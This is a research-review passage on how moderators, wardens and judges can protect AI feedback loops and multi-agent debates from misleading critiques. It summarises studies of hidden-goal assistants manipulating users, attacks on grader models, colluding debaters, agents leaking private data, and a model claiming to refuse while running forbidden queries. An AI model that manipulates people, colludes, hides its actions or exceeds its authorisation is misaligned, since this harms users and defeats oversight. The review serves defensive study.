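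Filtering works here because the deceptive draft differs from the other two. If two of the three drafts were deceptive and similar, the program would drop the honest one. It would also drop a lone correct answer if the other two agents had made the same honest mistake. Because it always divides the drafts into two groups, it drops a draft even when nobody is attacking. It cannot filter messages in a loop with one generator and one judge, because two conflicting messages contain no majority.

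## Moderators that warn without blocking

A moderator can also leave every message in place and attach a comment to it. The generator then reads the critique alongside a warning and decides which to follow. If the moderator wrongly flags a useful critique, the generator can still use it, which blocking would prevent. But misleading critiques also reach the generator, so this defence works only if the generator follows the warning.

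In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested the design on people and on language models. Their "warden" is a language model that protects a target, human or machine, from an AI assistant that may have a hidden goal. Each turn has three steps:

1. The assistant sends the target a message.
2. The warden reads the conversation so far and either writes the target a private note or stays silent.
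3. The target replies.

After the last turn, the target makes a decision, such as which of two candidates to hire. The warden sees everything the two parties write to each other but not their private reasoning. It cannot block or edit a message, and the assistant never sees its notes.

The warden's prompt instructs it to step in when it sees signs such as false urgency, suspicious claims or pressure that grows after the target resists, and to keep quiet if its concerns are speculative. Each note contains a risk level and a warning of two or three sentences with one concrete action. The prompt describes tactics, so the warden has to work out from the conversation whether the advice itself is sound.

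### Four decisions with real people

Wachowiak and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, then asked 120 people to make four decisions each with an AI assistant. For each person, two assistants had a hidden goal and two were honest. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the others had none. Gemini 3 Flash played the adversary, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the warden.

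Adversaries got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The table shows how many percentage points this rate fell in each scenario and what the warden did when the assistant was honest.

| Scenario | What the adversary wanted | Fall in adversary's success | Effect on honest assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fund with a high broker's fee and a lower expected return | 45 | Treated advice to maximise expected return as possible manipulation |
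| File access | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 | Users offered narrower access instead of refusing |
| Board pitch | A bold plan that the data did not favour | 38 | Users chose the better plan more often |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 | Mistook discussion of trade-offs for steering |

The fall in the hiring scenario was not statistically significant. Without a warden, the adversary did about as well there as elsewhere, so the warden's notes were less effective in hiring. This is probably because the other three scenarios offer something definite to check. Anyone can calculate a fund's expected return, and a simple website project doesn't require access to every personal file. Choosing between two candidates means weighing different strengths, and an honest consultant will do that by questioning the current favourite, just as a dishonest one will.

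In one mistaken note, the moderator warned a participant that the assistant was raising new doubts about the chosen candidate immediately after the participant had expressed a preference. The assistant was honest, and a good adviser would raise doubts at that moment.

The warden made a similar mistake in its investment notes. In one conversation, it correctly told a participant to stick with the Anchor fund, which had the best expected value, while an adversary pushed a fund called Harbor. But in another, it flagged an honest broker for "consistently emphasizing Anchor", apparently reacting to the broker's persistence without checking whether the recommendation was right.

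Overall, the warden lowered the success of honest assistants, meaning how often the user made the appropriate decision, by 8.6 points. If missing a good decision is as bad as making a bad one, these averages imply that the warden helps on balance when more than about 20% of assistants are hostile (8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0)). The 8.6-point drop probably overstates the harm, because it counts users who offered narrower file access as failures.

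### Simulations with language models as targets

Wachowiak and colleagues also built COAX-Bench, a set of 14 simulated scenarios in which a language model takes the target's place. In one, a sales representative tries to sell a charity a subscription it does not need. In another, an AI confined to a test environment asks its safety operator for internet access. The researchers ran 16,212 interactions in all.

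The main experiment covered seven model families, with each family's strongest model as the adversary and its weakest as the target. The warden cut the adversary's success from 34.7% to 12.3%. It also lowered the success of honest assistants by 14.8 points, so false alarms did more harm relative to the benefit than they did with people. By the same calculation as before, about 40% of assistants would have to be hostile for the warden to help on balance.

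The warden's capability made little difference. Adversaries succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the target, 12.8% against a mid-sized one and 10.8% against one as capable as the adversary. Only the gap between the weakest and strongest wardens was statistically significant.

In a harder test, three strong adversaries (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) faced three easily persuaded targets, and the smallest model from each of the seven families served in turn as warden. All seven wardens reduced the adversaries' success, but several also made honest assistants less successful. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the very small Gemma 3 4B best balanced these two effects. A prompt telling the target to watch for manipulation, used without a warden, was competitive, though several wardens did better.

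The targets' assigned personalities mattered more. Without a warden, the adversary's success rate ranged from 24.5% to 50% depending on the target's profile. With one, it ranged from 9.9% to 16%. The warden therefore lowered the rate by at least 34 points for the most easily persuaded profile and by less than 15 for the least easily persuaded. Giving the adversary the target's profile did not help it against these targets or against people.

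The content of the notes also mattered. Adversaries succeeded 23 points more often when the warden could send only a fixed notice that the conversation carried some risk than when it could explain the danger and recommend a response.

Language models were harder to manipulate than people in the four scenarios that both groups faced. When the assistant was hostile, the models also followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did, so the simulations are a poor guide to how much a warden would help people. In a feedback loop the target is a model, so how closely models follow the advice may be the more relevant result.

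### Other warnings tested on people

Two other studies tested how well warnings protect people from a manipulative chatbot. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example by praising an expensive hotel with lower ratings. When a separate model detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and a prompt invited the user to think again.

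Users followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time with no warning and 53.7% with a prompt they could dismiss. When they had to write a reply before continuing, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. Two kinds of briefing before the conversation also had no significant effect, with rates of about 60%. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate benefits from these designs.

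In the group with dismissable prompts, the detector raised about four false alarms per person on messages that the researchers had scripted as neutral, and it missed about one of the ten scripted attempts at manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only where the chatbot was steering people, so their results do not show what harm the false alarms did.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) took the warning labels from the manipulator's own plan, which removed almost all detection errors. Among 488 people, beliefs moved towards the chatbot's hidden goal by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without warnings and by 3.3 points with them. This suggests what warnings could achieve with an excellent detector. When the researchers tried a model that read only the conversation, its labels agreed with human annotators' labels barely more often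 than chance. The study had no honest chatbot, so it could not measure whether the warnings made people distrust good advice.

### From a hidden adviser to a judge

Some of these results should carry over to a generator facing a judge. A warden can help even when it is no more capable than its target, and an explanation works better than an alarm alone. The timing is also similar, since the warden's note reaches the target before it replies, and a moderator's warning could reach the generator before it revises.

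An adviser with a hidden goal gives the warden more evidence than a judge does. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiments, the adversary spent eight or more turns pushing for a particular decision, and the warden could use that pushing as evidence. A judge can overturn an answer with one polite sentence. The critique that changed Au to Ag contains no urgency, guilt or mounting pressure, and it closely resembles the one that corrected Sydney to Canberra. A warden that looks for manipulative tactics would treat the two alike. It has a better chance of catching a judge that cites invented studies, provided it can look them up.

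A generator may also trust the moderator too much. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that labelling a source as an authority made models more likely to choose the answer it endorsed, whether that answer was right or wrong. COAX-Bench introduced the warden to its targets as a "security advisor", which may have made them more likely to heed its false alarms as well as its true ones.

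One alternative is to make the target agent more vigilant. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as avoiding online shopping scams. Its "vigilance harness" helped agents recover the performance they had lost to malicious advice while still benefiting from good advice.

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, explains that a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so any defence that undoes only harmful revisions must be able to tell whether it was. Hu tested how well signals from the generator, such as its stated confidence, could indicate this. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One filter caught about 95% of harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones.

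This limit applies to what the generator knows about itself. A separate moderator that knows the subject can do better, whether it blocks or warns. Hu also found that models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when a panel of peers was unanimously wrong as when the panel was mixed. A warning that argues for the original answer might help as a mixed panel does, by giving the generator a second opinion to weigh against the critique before it revises.

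### Why a warning is never robust

The economists Kominers and Shapiro (2026), in *Robust Content Moderation*, ask what a moderator can guarantee if it controls the message but not the reader. Their model has four parts:

- The state, θ, is the truth about some question.
- The sender, who may or may not know the state, produces a signal s.
- The moderator knows both θ and s and chooses the message m that goes forward. It may pass on the signal, block it, flag it as false or rewrite it.
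- The receiver sees only m and takes an action.

In a feedback loop, the state would be the correct answer, the sender would be the judge and the receiver would be the generator. The outcome is the probability of each action in each state. Kominers and Shapiro write it as Ξ(σ, μ, α), where σ is the sender's rule for choosing signals, μ is the moderator's policy and α is the receiver's rule for responding to messages. They compare μ with a default policy, μ₀, which usually passes every signal on unchanged.

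A policy is effective if it changes the outcome for a given receiver, so that Ξ(σ, μ, α) ≠ Ξ(σ, μ₀, α). It is robustly effective if, in addition, no other response rule α′ could restore the old outcome:

Ξ(σ, μ, α′) ≠ Ξ(σ, μ₀, α) for every α′

Kominers and Shapiro show that a policy can meet this condition only by removing information about the state. If the receiver can reconstruct the original message from the moderated one, it can respond as it would have without a moderator. A flag doesn't meet the condition, because the receiver can ignore it and read the original message. This holds even though the moderator in the model knows the truth.

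A receiver may also have a reason to ignore the flag. In one of Kominers and Shapiro's examples, a social media platform flags a false claim about vaccine safety, but a user who reads the claim thinks the platform's flags reflect bias and carry no information about vaccines. Given that belief, the user sensibly acts on the claim as if the flag were absent. Kominers and Shapiro prove that, under a mild mathematical condition, some belief of this kind exists for every policy that does not remove information.

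Blocking is not always robust either. The crudest hypercritical judge makes the same discouraging remarks about right and wrong answers, so blocking its critiques removes no information about which answers are right. A generator that never saw them could still abandon its answers at the same rate. There is no reason to expect a real generator to do this, but the robustness criterion is demanding enough to count the possibility.

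A malicious judge's objections carry information because the judge objects only to correct answers. If the moderator replaces each objection with a notice that it has blocked something, the generator can still tell which answers the judge attacked and could abandon the same ones. To prevent this, the moderator would have to delete the objections without any notice.

Senders can adapt too. If a platform erases correct instructions for building a bomb, a sender can write the steps in reverse order, and a reader who knows the trick can restore them. To stop such workarounds, the moderator must remove the information in every form the sender might use.

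Unlike warnings, removal also blocks beneficial uses of the information. If the same instructions also explain how to make a harmless fertiliser, erasing them prevents both uses. In general, a moderator cannot remove information to rule out the worst outcomes without also losing the better outcomes that depend on it. A critique that points to a real weakness in an answer poses the same problem, because the generator may respond by repairing the answer or by abandoning it.

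### Whether the warden's success conflicts with the theory

The two sets of results are compatible, because robustness concerns what a moderator can guarantee however the receiver responds, while Wachowiak and colleagues measured how particular people and models responded. The warden was effective for them, but any of them could have ignored its notes. Kominers and Shapiro themselves cite survey experiments in which people believed statements less when they were flagged as false, including people who had little trust in fact-checkers.

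They also give two conditions under which a moderator can improve outcomes by adding information. It must know something that no sender would otherwise supply, and the receiver must believe that it does. Both conditions may be harder to meet in prolonged use than they were in the warden experiments. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 after a short study, before repeated false alarms had much chance to erode it. The published prompt for the adversary does not mention a warden, so the adversary had no reason to discredit one. A hostile judge that knew about the moderator could claim in its critique that the moderator's warnings are unreliable.

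A feedback loop relaxes one assumption of the theory. A social media company cannot dictate how its users react to a warning, but a developer can prompt the generator to disregard any critique that carries one. If the generator always obeyed, the warning would have the same effect as a block. But generators don't always obey, as Ming and colleagues found when they told generators to treat feedback critically.

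Wolf and colleagues tested a mixture of agents and found that removing the outlying draft worked far better than labelling it and leaving it visible. But the label did not explain what was wrong with the deceptive draft. The warden's explanations added a lot, so this comparison may understate how effective a good warning can be.

The accuracy formula gives another way to compare the two designs. A warning's catch rate is the share of harmful critiques that the moderator flags, multiplied by the share of those warnings that the generator obeys. If the moderator flags 90% and the generator obeys 80%, the catch rate is 72%, compared with 90% if the moderator blocked the critiques it flagged. GPT-4o needed a catch rate of about 95% on school science questions, so even if the moderator flagged every harmful critique, the generator would have to obey about 95% of the warnings.

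A generator that ignores some warnings also keeps some useful critiques that the moderator flagged by mistake. Suppose the same moderator wrongly flags 20% of useful critiques. With the rates measured for o3-mini on graduate-level science questions, blocking would give an accuracy of about 80%. Warning would give about 77% if the generator obeyed 80% of correct and mistaken warnings alike. If it obeyed 95% of the correct warnings and only 30% of the mistaken ones, accuracy would be about 81%, slightly better than blocking, though a generator that could tell them apart this well would need the moderator less.

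## When the moderator is misled by the same critique

Blocking, rewriting and warning all depend on the moderator judging the critique correctly, and it has to read the critique to do so. An argument that would persuade the generator may therefore persuade the moderator first. The risk is greatest when the moderator is too weak to check the argument, when it shares the judge's mistaken belief, or when the critique quotes real sources that all support the wrong answer.

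### When the moderator is weaker than the other models

A small moderator costs less to run, so developers may use one even when the generator and judge are more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how well a weak model assesses the work of stronger ones. A strong model wrote a solution, and a second copy of it chose whether to endorse or attack that solution. After both had argued their case, a weaker model labelled the solution correct or incorrect. These three roles correspond to the generator, judge and moderator of a feedback loop, except that the generator never revised its solution. The judge was honest, since it could argue for whichever verdict it had reached. In a comparison version with no judge, the moderator saw only the generator's defence of its own work.

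The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require a model to infer a rule from example grids and apply it exactly. The score, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a moderator can't do well by always giving the same verdict. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts in which the moderator did its own checking.

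| Task | Generator and judge | Moderator | Solved alone: generator, moderator (%) | Gain from adding the judge (points) | Checked, no judge (%) | Checked, with judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 74, 65 | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63, 13 | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61, 29 | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
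| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68, 59 | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 65, 52 | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The judge helped in three of the five pairings. The changes in the other two were not statistically significant, although the tests could have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes this as a capability threshold that the moderator must reach.

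The ability to solve the task does not by itself determine which models benefit. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles alone and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not. In the three successful pairings, the judge was better than the moderator at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the moderator checked the judge's claims for itself. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, so the results can't show which condition matters more.

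Two programming problems illustrate the difference. In the first, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, and it rejected only totals below *n*. Without a judge, the moderator tried the supplied examples and approved the program. After the judge pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, the moderator worked through a case with three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

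In the second example, the judge correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0. The moderator, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection with high confidence after drawing up a table of checks that included a special case for *n* = 0, which the program did not contain. A moderator that makes this kind of error might also invent a check to uphold a false objection.

Even the successful pairings offer limited reassurance that a moderator would resist a malicious judge. The moderator's score in those pairings was within 3 points of the judge's, so it had largely adopted the judge's view. Following the judge works well when the judge is honest and better informed, but a malicious judge is also better informed, and a moderator that followed it as closely would give up correct answers.

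Most of the gain also came from the moderators getting better at upholding sound objections, whereas a defence against misleading critiques needs them to reject unsound ones. Adding the judge raised the F1 score for incorrect solutions by 21 to 25 points, but the score for correct ones by only 4 to 7. The moderators had little practice at rejecting unsound objections because the judges mostly erred by approving solutions they should have rejected.

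A stronger moderator relied much less on the judge. Without a judge, Qwen3.5 122B scored 80.5 as moderator, compared with 69.2 for the 35B model. With a judge, both scored between 83 and 84. The larger model could assess more of the solutions by itself, so it would also have had more grounds for rejecting a false objection.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in advanced mathematics, provides similar evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the work of the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while all three models found Sonnet 4's own errors easier to catch. If the same is true of critiques, a weak moderator will have most trouble with false objections from a strong judge. This possibility weakens the case, suggested by Marro and colleagues' mathematics contest, for letting a cheap moderator settle disputes between far stronger models.

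Letting the generator reply may compensate for some of this weakness. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals changed almost nothing because the judge's opening statement supplied the whole benefit, but their debaters had no training in debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes debaters that learned from a model's verdicts. When the researchers weakened that model, its verdicts became much less accurate after one statement from each side. A further rebuttal from the first debater brought accuracy nearly back to the standard model's level. A reply may therefore matter more against a judge that has learned to persuade. It would help only if the generator defended its answer, which generators often fail to do under criticism.

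### Mistakes that models share

A capable moderator can still uphold a misleading critique if it believes the same falsehood as the judge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this might happen by comparing the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

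Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Choosing models from different companies made no clear difference. Across six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

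If the correlation between the four moderators is 0.56, rather than the 0.3 assumed in the earlier calculation, the estimated share of harmful critiques that get past all four rises from 6.6% to about 14%. This figure is only a guide, because rulings on critiques may be more or less correlated than these choices between responses.

Hossain and colleagues reduced the overlap by combining leading models with small open-weight models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, and a moderator that is often wrong is of little use even if its errors are independent. On one set of questions, a vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, while the three best models alone reached 93.3%. The mixed group did best on a set of safety questions, where the leading models were less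 accurate.

Other measurements differ on how much a different model family helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 evaluator configurations that checked product descriptions for online shops. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so using a different family reduced the overlap in that test.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time. Kohli calculates that the panel supplied only about two independent votes, and the best model alone did about as well as the panel. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since the answer counted as right was the one most of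 100 human annotators chose.

It also matters which agent's model family the moderator shares. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different family from the model that wrote the answer. Checkers were more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after the researchers adjusted for its general leniency.

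In a feedback loop, a moderator from the generator's family would therefore tend to favour the generator's answers, which would protect correct answers but also wrong ones, raising the false-block rate. A moderator from the judge's family would be more likely to make the same mistake as an honest but wrong critique, which would lower the catch rate. Both effects are reasons to use a moderator from a third family, although none of these studies tested one in a feedback loop.

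Using a moderator from a third model family would help less against a malicious judge. Such a judge deliberately argues for a wrong answer, so its argument doesn't come from a mistake the moderator might also make. The outcome then depends on whether the moderator has enough knowledge to spot the flaw in the argument.

The most direct test of adding an outside model only weakly supports doing so. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed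 no advantage over the original model.

The comparison is also fragile. Three runs of the same-model review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the 56.7% figure comes from the best run. Song excluded some of the other records because their origin was uncertain.

Outside reviewers also raised false alarms. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of these came from gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, and most of those claimed that a tool or feature in the text did not exist. A moderator with the same gap would uphold a critique that made the same claim.

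### Biases that grow during an argument

A moderator can also react to features of a message that are unrelated to whether it is true. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied four biases in models that compare two answers to the same question. Position bias favours an answer because of where it appears in the order, verbosity bias favours longer answers, and bandwagon bias favours whichever answer is said to be popular. Chain-of-thought bias is a change of verdict when the model first reasons through the question itself.

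The researchers altered the prompt to trigger each bias and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same. To test for bandwagon bias, they added a sentence claiming that most people preferred one of the answers. On one benchmark, single models gave a different verdict 22% to 27% of the time with that sentence added. A critique that claims a consensus might influence a moderator in the same way.

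Ma and colleagues then compared two arrangements. In a debate, one model gave a verdict, a critic told to offer a different view responded, and the first model could revise its verdict over three rounds. In meta-judging, a model read the finished verdicts of two to four other models and either chose one or wrote its own. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

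| Arrangement | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 79.3 | 81.4 |
| Debate with a copy of itself, first round | 66.7 | 77.3 |
| Debate with a copy of itself, third round | 64.8 | 72.7 |
| Debate with a debiased critic, third round | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Meta-judge choosing from four verdicts | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| The same, with a debiased verdict added | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| Meta-judge writing a verdict after reading four | 81.9 | 83.3 |
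| The same, with a debiased verdict added | 81.7 | 82.7 |

Most of the drop in consistency came in the first exchange of a debate, and further rounds did not reverse it. On average, this held for all four biases, and larger models were affected too. Meta-judging usually lowered consistency by no more than about 2%. These figures may partly reflect noise, since a verdict has more chances to change at random over several messages, and the consistency score counts such changes as bias.

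The debiased agent was a model that the researchers had altered internally so that the order of the answers could not affect it. When it acted as the critic in a debate on the benchmark in the table, it restored the other model's consistency to at least the level that model reached alone. On a second benchmark it did so for GPT-4o mini, but Llama 3.3 70B reached only 78.8%, compared with 82.3% alone. Adding the debiased agent's verdict to those the meta-judge read made little difference. When the meta-judge had to choose a verdict, it did not favour the debiased agent's. Adding a reliable moderator to a panel may therefore achieve little if the model that makes the final decision can't tell which member is reliable.

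These results favour a feedback loop in which the moderator reads the dispute and rules on it without arguing with the judge. However, meta-judges that read only two verdicts were less consistent than single models. A moderator in a loop with one judge reads only one critique, so it may not gain the stability that Ma and colleagues found with larger pools.

### Genuine evidence for the wrong answer

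Grounded critiques, which reduce most generators' accuracy on WAFER-QA by more than half, can mislead even a capable and unbiased moderator. If the moderator sees only the question, the answer and the critique, every passage available to it is genuine and relevant but supports the wrong answer.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) points out that evaluators without sources have nothing in their input that distinguishes a well-supported step of reasoning from a fluent but unsupported one. Its proposed remedy is to compare each step with retrieved documents and score it from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). If the judge has chosen the documents, this comparison can make matters worse, because the misleading step will score well. A moderator needs information that the quoted pages leave out to reject the case for aluminium cans in the petroleum question, such as the fact that plastic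 soda bottles are made from petroleum.

The obvious remedy is to let the moderator search for evidence itself. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system for checking long tasks, explains that this could help even when the checker is the same model that produced the answers. Although the model had the same search tools while writing, a checker can use them to investigate one disputed claim and may find evidence that all the answers omitted.

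Every question in WAFER-QA has a wrong answer with plausible support on the web, so a moderator that searched for confirmation of the critique would probably find it. The moderator should also search for evidence that supports the generator's answer.

A good search would leave the moderator with true statements on both sides, and models often handle this badly. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The prompt described when to choose "conflicting", told the models not to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three examples. Four recent models still picked a side on 21% to 48% of the claims, and a panel of three did so on 19%.

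One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel read both and answered "refuted" with 96% confidence. A reader could defend that verdict, and the reliability of the dataset's "conflicting" labels is unknown, so some of these errors may be reasonable judgements.

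The models already had evidence for both sides, so more evidence wouldn't have prevented these errors. When Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. A moderator could therefore answer that question separately before giving its verdict. But splitting the task helped only partly in Xu's tests, and some of the improvement came from the models labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting.

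Models also picked a side at similar rates when the evidence was insufficient. A moderator that sees only the judge's quotations should often answer "unknown", but these results suggest that offering that verdict won't ensure the moderator uses it when it should. None of these studies gave a moderator its own search and then showed it selectively quoted sources, so they don't measure how much a search would protect the generator.

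### What a different prompt or model changes

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RobustJudge, a system for testing how easily an attacker can manipulate a model that grades answers. They tried 15 attacks and 8 defences on 13 models, with tasks including translation, programming and mathematics. The attacker wrote the answer being graded and tried to get a high score for a poor answer. Some attacks inserted instructions for the grader, and others added fake reasoning or repeatedly adjusted the text to raise the score. In a feedback loop, a hostile judge could put similar text into its critique to influence the moderator.

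No family of models resisted every attack, and reasoning models had no consistent advantage. Which model did best depended on the measure. JudgeLM 13B, a model trained for grading, had the lowest average rate of successful attacks, while GPT-4o had the smallest average rise in scores. A moderator's skill at the task is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist manipulation.

The wording of the grading prompt also made a large difference. The prompts Li and colleagues tested were all clear and well organised, yet some were much easier to exploit than others. A prompt they had optimised for robustness resisted several attacks better than the existing ones.

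The defence that stopped the most attacks, breaking the text into different units before the grader read it, also made ordinary grading much worse. Asking another model to look for manipulation gave a better balance between stopping attacks and grading accurately, but it required an extra call for every answer. Defences can also look stronger than they are. Standard attacks had little effect on a commercial grading service run by Alibaba Cloud, but optimised text with a long suffix still raised its scores.

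These attacks mostly exploit the way a grader reads text, so resistance to them doesn't show that a moderator can recognise a bad argument. A more specific instruction to be careful may not give it that ability. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that warning an evaluator about manipulation reduces the manipulation's effect but doesn't eliminate it, and can make the evaluator miss more genuine successes.

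Elasky and colleagues ran into a similar problem by accident. Their original prompt told the moderator to treat the generator's defence as biased and to do its own check. When they removed these and two related instructions, the 35B moderator's score without a judge rose from 69.2 to 77.4, while the larger moderator's score barely changed. They also looked at cases where the smaller moderator had rejected a program that both the generator and the judge considered correct. It had often made up a counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes. In those cases, the instruction to be sceptical had led the moderator to raise false objections of its own.

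## What stays exposed when a moderator rules only on answers

Even a moderator that recognises every misleading critique protects only the answers it rules on. Suppose a critique leads the generator to open a private file, email a customer and then change its answer. The moderator can restore the original answer, but the generator has already read the file and sent the email.

An agent's text is also a poor guide to its actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a model that replied that it had to follow data protection rules while running forbidden queries on clinical data. A moderator that read only the reply would have seen a refusal. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that, in some cases, models used tools to carry out up to 66% of the requests they refused in chat.

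Messages and stored notes can cause harm that never appears in the answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 1,000 workplace scenarios involving private data. Teams of agents leaked data in 27.2% of final outputs, compared with 43.2% for single agents. But the leak rate was 68.8% for messages between agents and 46.7% for shared memory. In one healthcare workflow, the user received a harmless appointment confirmation, but one agent had sent another the patient's complete medical record. The study used a strict standard, counting any private data the task did not require as a leak, even if only the system's own agents saw it.

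### Answers and actions in MADBench

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both unauthorised actions and damage to answers in the same debate system. Five debaters each propose an answer, read the others' responses and revise. An orchestrator presides over the debate, reads the final responses and decides the answer. The debaters can read files and search documents, but only the orchestrator can change files, send messages or make payments. The tasks include 200 questions and 56 office, travel and banking jobs. Most tests used GPT-4o in every role.

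The benchmark has three main measures:

- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions answered correctly without an attack that the system gets wrong under attack.
- The incorrect read and write rate (IRW) is the share of tasks in which the system reads or changes something that the task did not authorise.
- The amplification factor (AF) is the result for the debate divided by the result for a single agent under the same attack. A value above 1 means that debate made the attack more effective.

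In one set-up, three of the five debaters colluded. When they aimed for a wrong answer, the ASR was 28.3%, which fits 15 of 53 questions. The IRW was 100% when they aimed for an unauthorised read and 96% when they aimed for an unauthorised write. The ASR stayed below 4% in both of these cases, so a moderator that checked only the answers would have found almost nothing wrong.

The 100% figure may mean little, because the IRW formula counts reads by the colluding debaters. The result for writes is more worrying, because debaters cannot write, so the orchestrator must have carried out every unauthorised write. However, the IRW may also include some tasks with only an unauthorised read.

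The table shows how the results changed with the number of attackers, the number of debate rounds and the model. The colluding debaters aimed for a wrong answer in every case.

| Under the attacker's control | Model | Debate rounds | ASR (%) | IRW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One debater | GPT-4o | 1 | 14.8 | 58 |
| Two debaters | GPT-4o | 1 | 17.0 | 60 |
| Three debaters | GPT-4o | 1 | 28.3 | 49 |
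| Three debaters | GPT-4o | 2 | 26.9 | 55 |
| Three debaters | GPT-4o | 3 | 33.3 | 47 |
| Three debaters | GPT-5 | 1 | 6.9 | 12 |
| Three debaters | GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 3.3 | 7 |
| The orchestrator | GPT-4o | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Extra rounds changed the outcome on only a few questions. Newer models did much better, but these tests don't show how well they would resist attackers who try to trigger an action.

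The IRW was around 50% even though these debaters weren't trying to cause an unauthorised action, and it did not rise when there were more of them. The orchestrator might have taken some of these actions without an attack. In two published examples, it gave the right answer but also saved a file that nobody had asked for. The IRW counts actions that would have happened anyway, so it overstates what attackers achieve.

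Every debate in MADBench has an orchestrator and is compared only with a single agent, so the results do not isolate the orchestrator's effect. Liu and colleagues believe the orchestrator protects answers by comparing the evidence. When they planted false documents in three debaters' search results, the ASR was 74% of the single agent's. In one case, three debaters named the wrong Nobel laureate and two named the right one. The orchestrator sided with the two because their sources were better, whereas a majority vote would have picked the wrong answer. But under the same attack, the IRW was 36% for the debate and zero for the single agent.

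The orchestrator can also be the weak point. At most 3.3% of honest debaters who began with the right answer switched to a wrong one, far below the 28.3% attack success rate. In one example, the two honest debaters became unsure of the right answer, and the orchestrator chose the wrong one because three debaters agreed on it.

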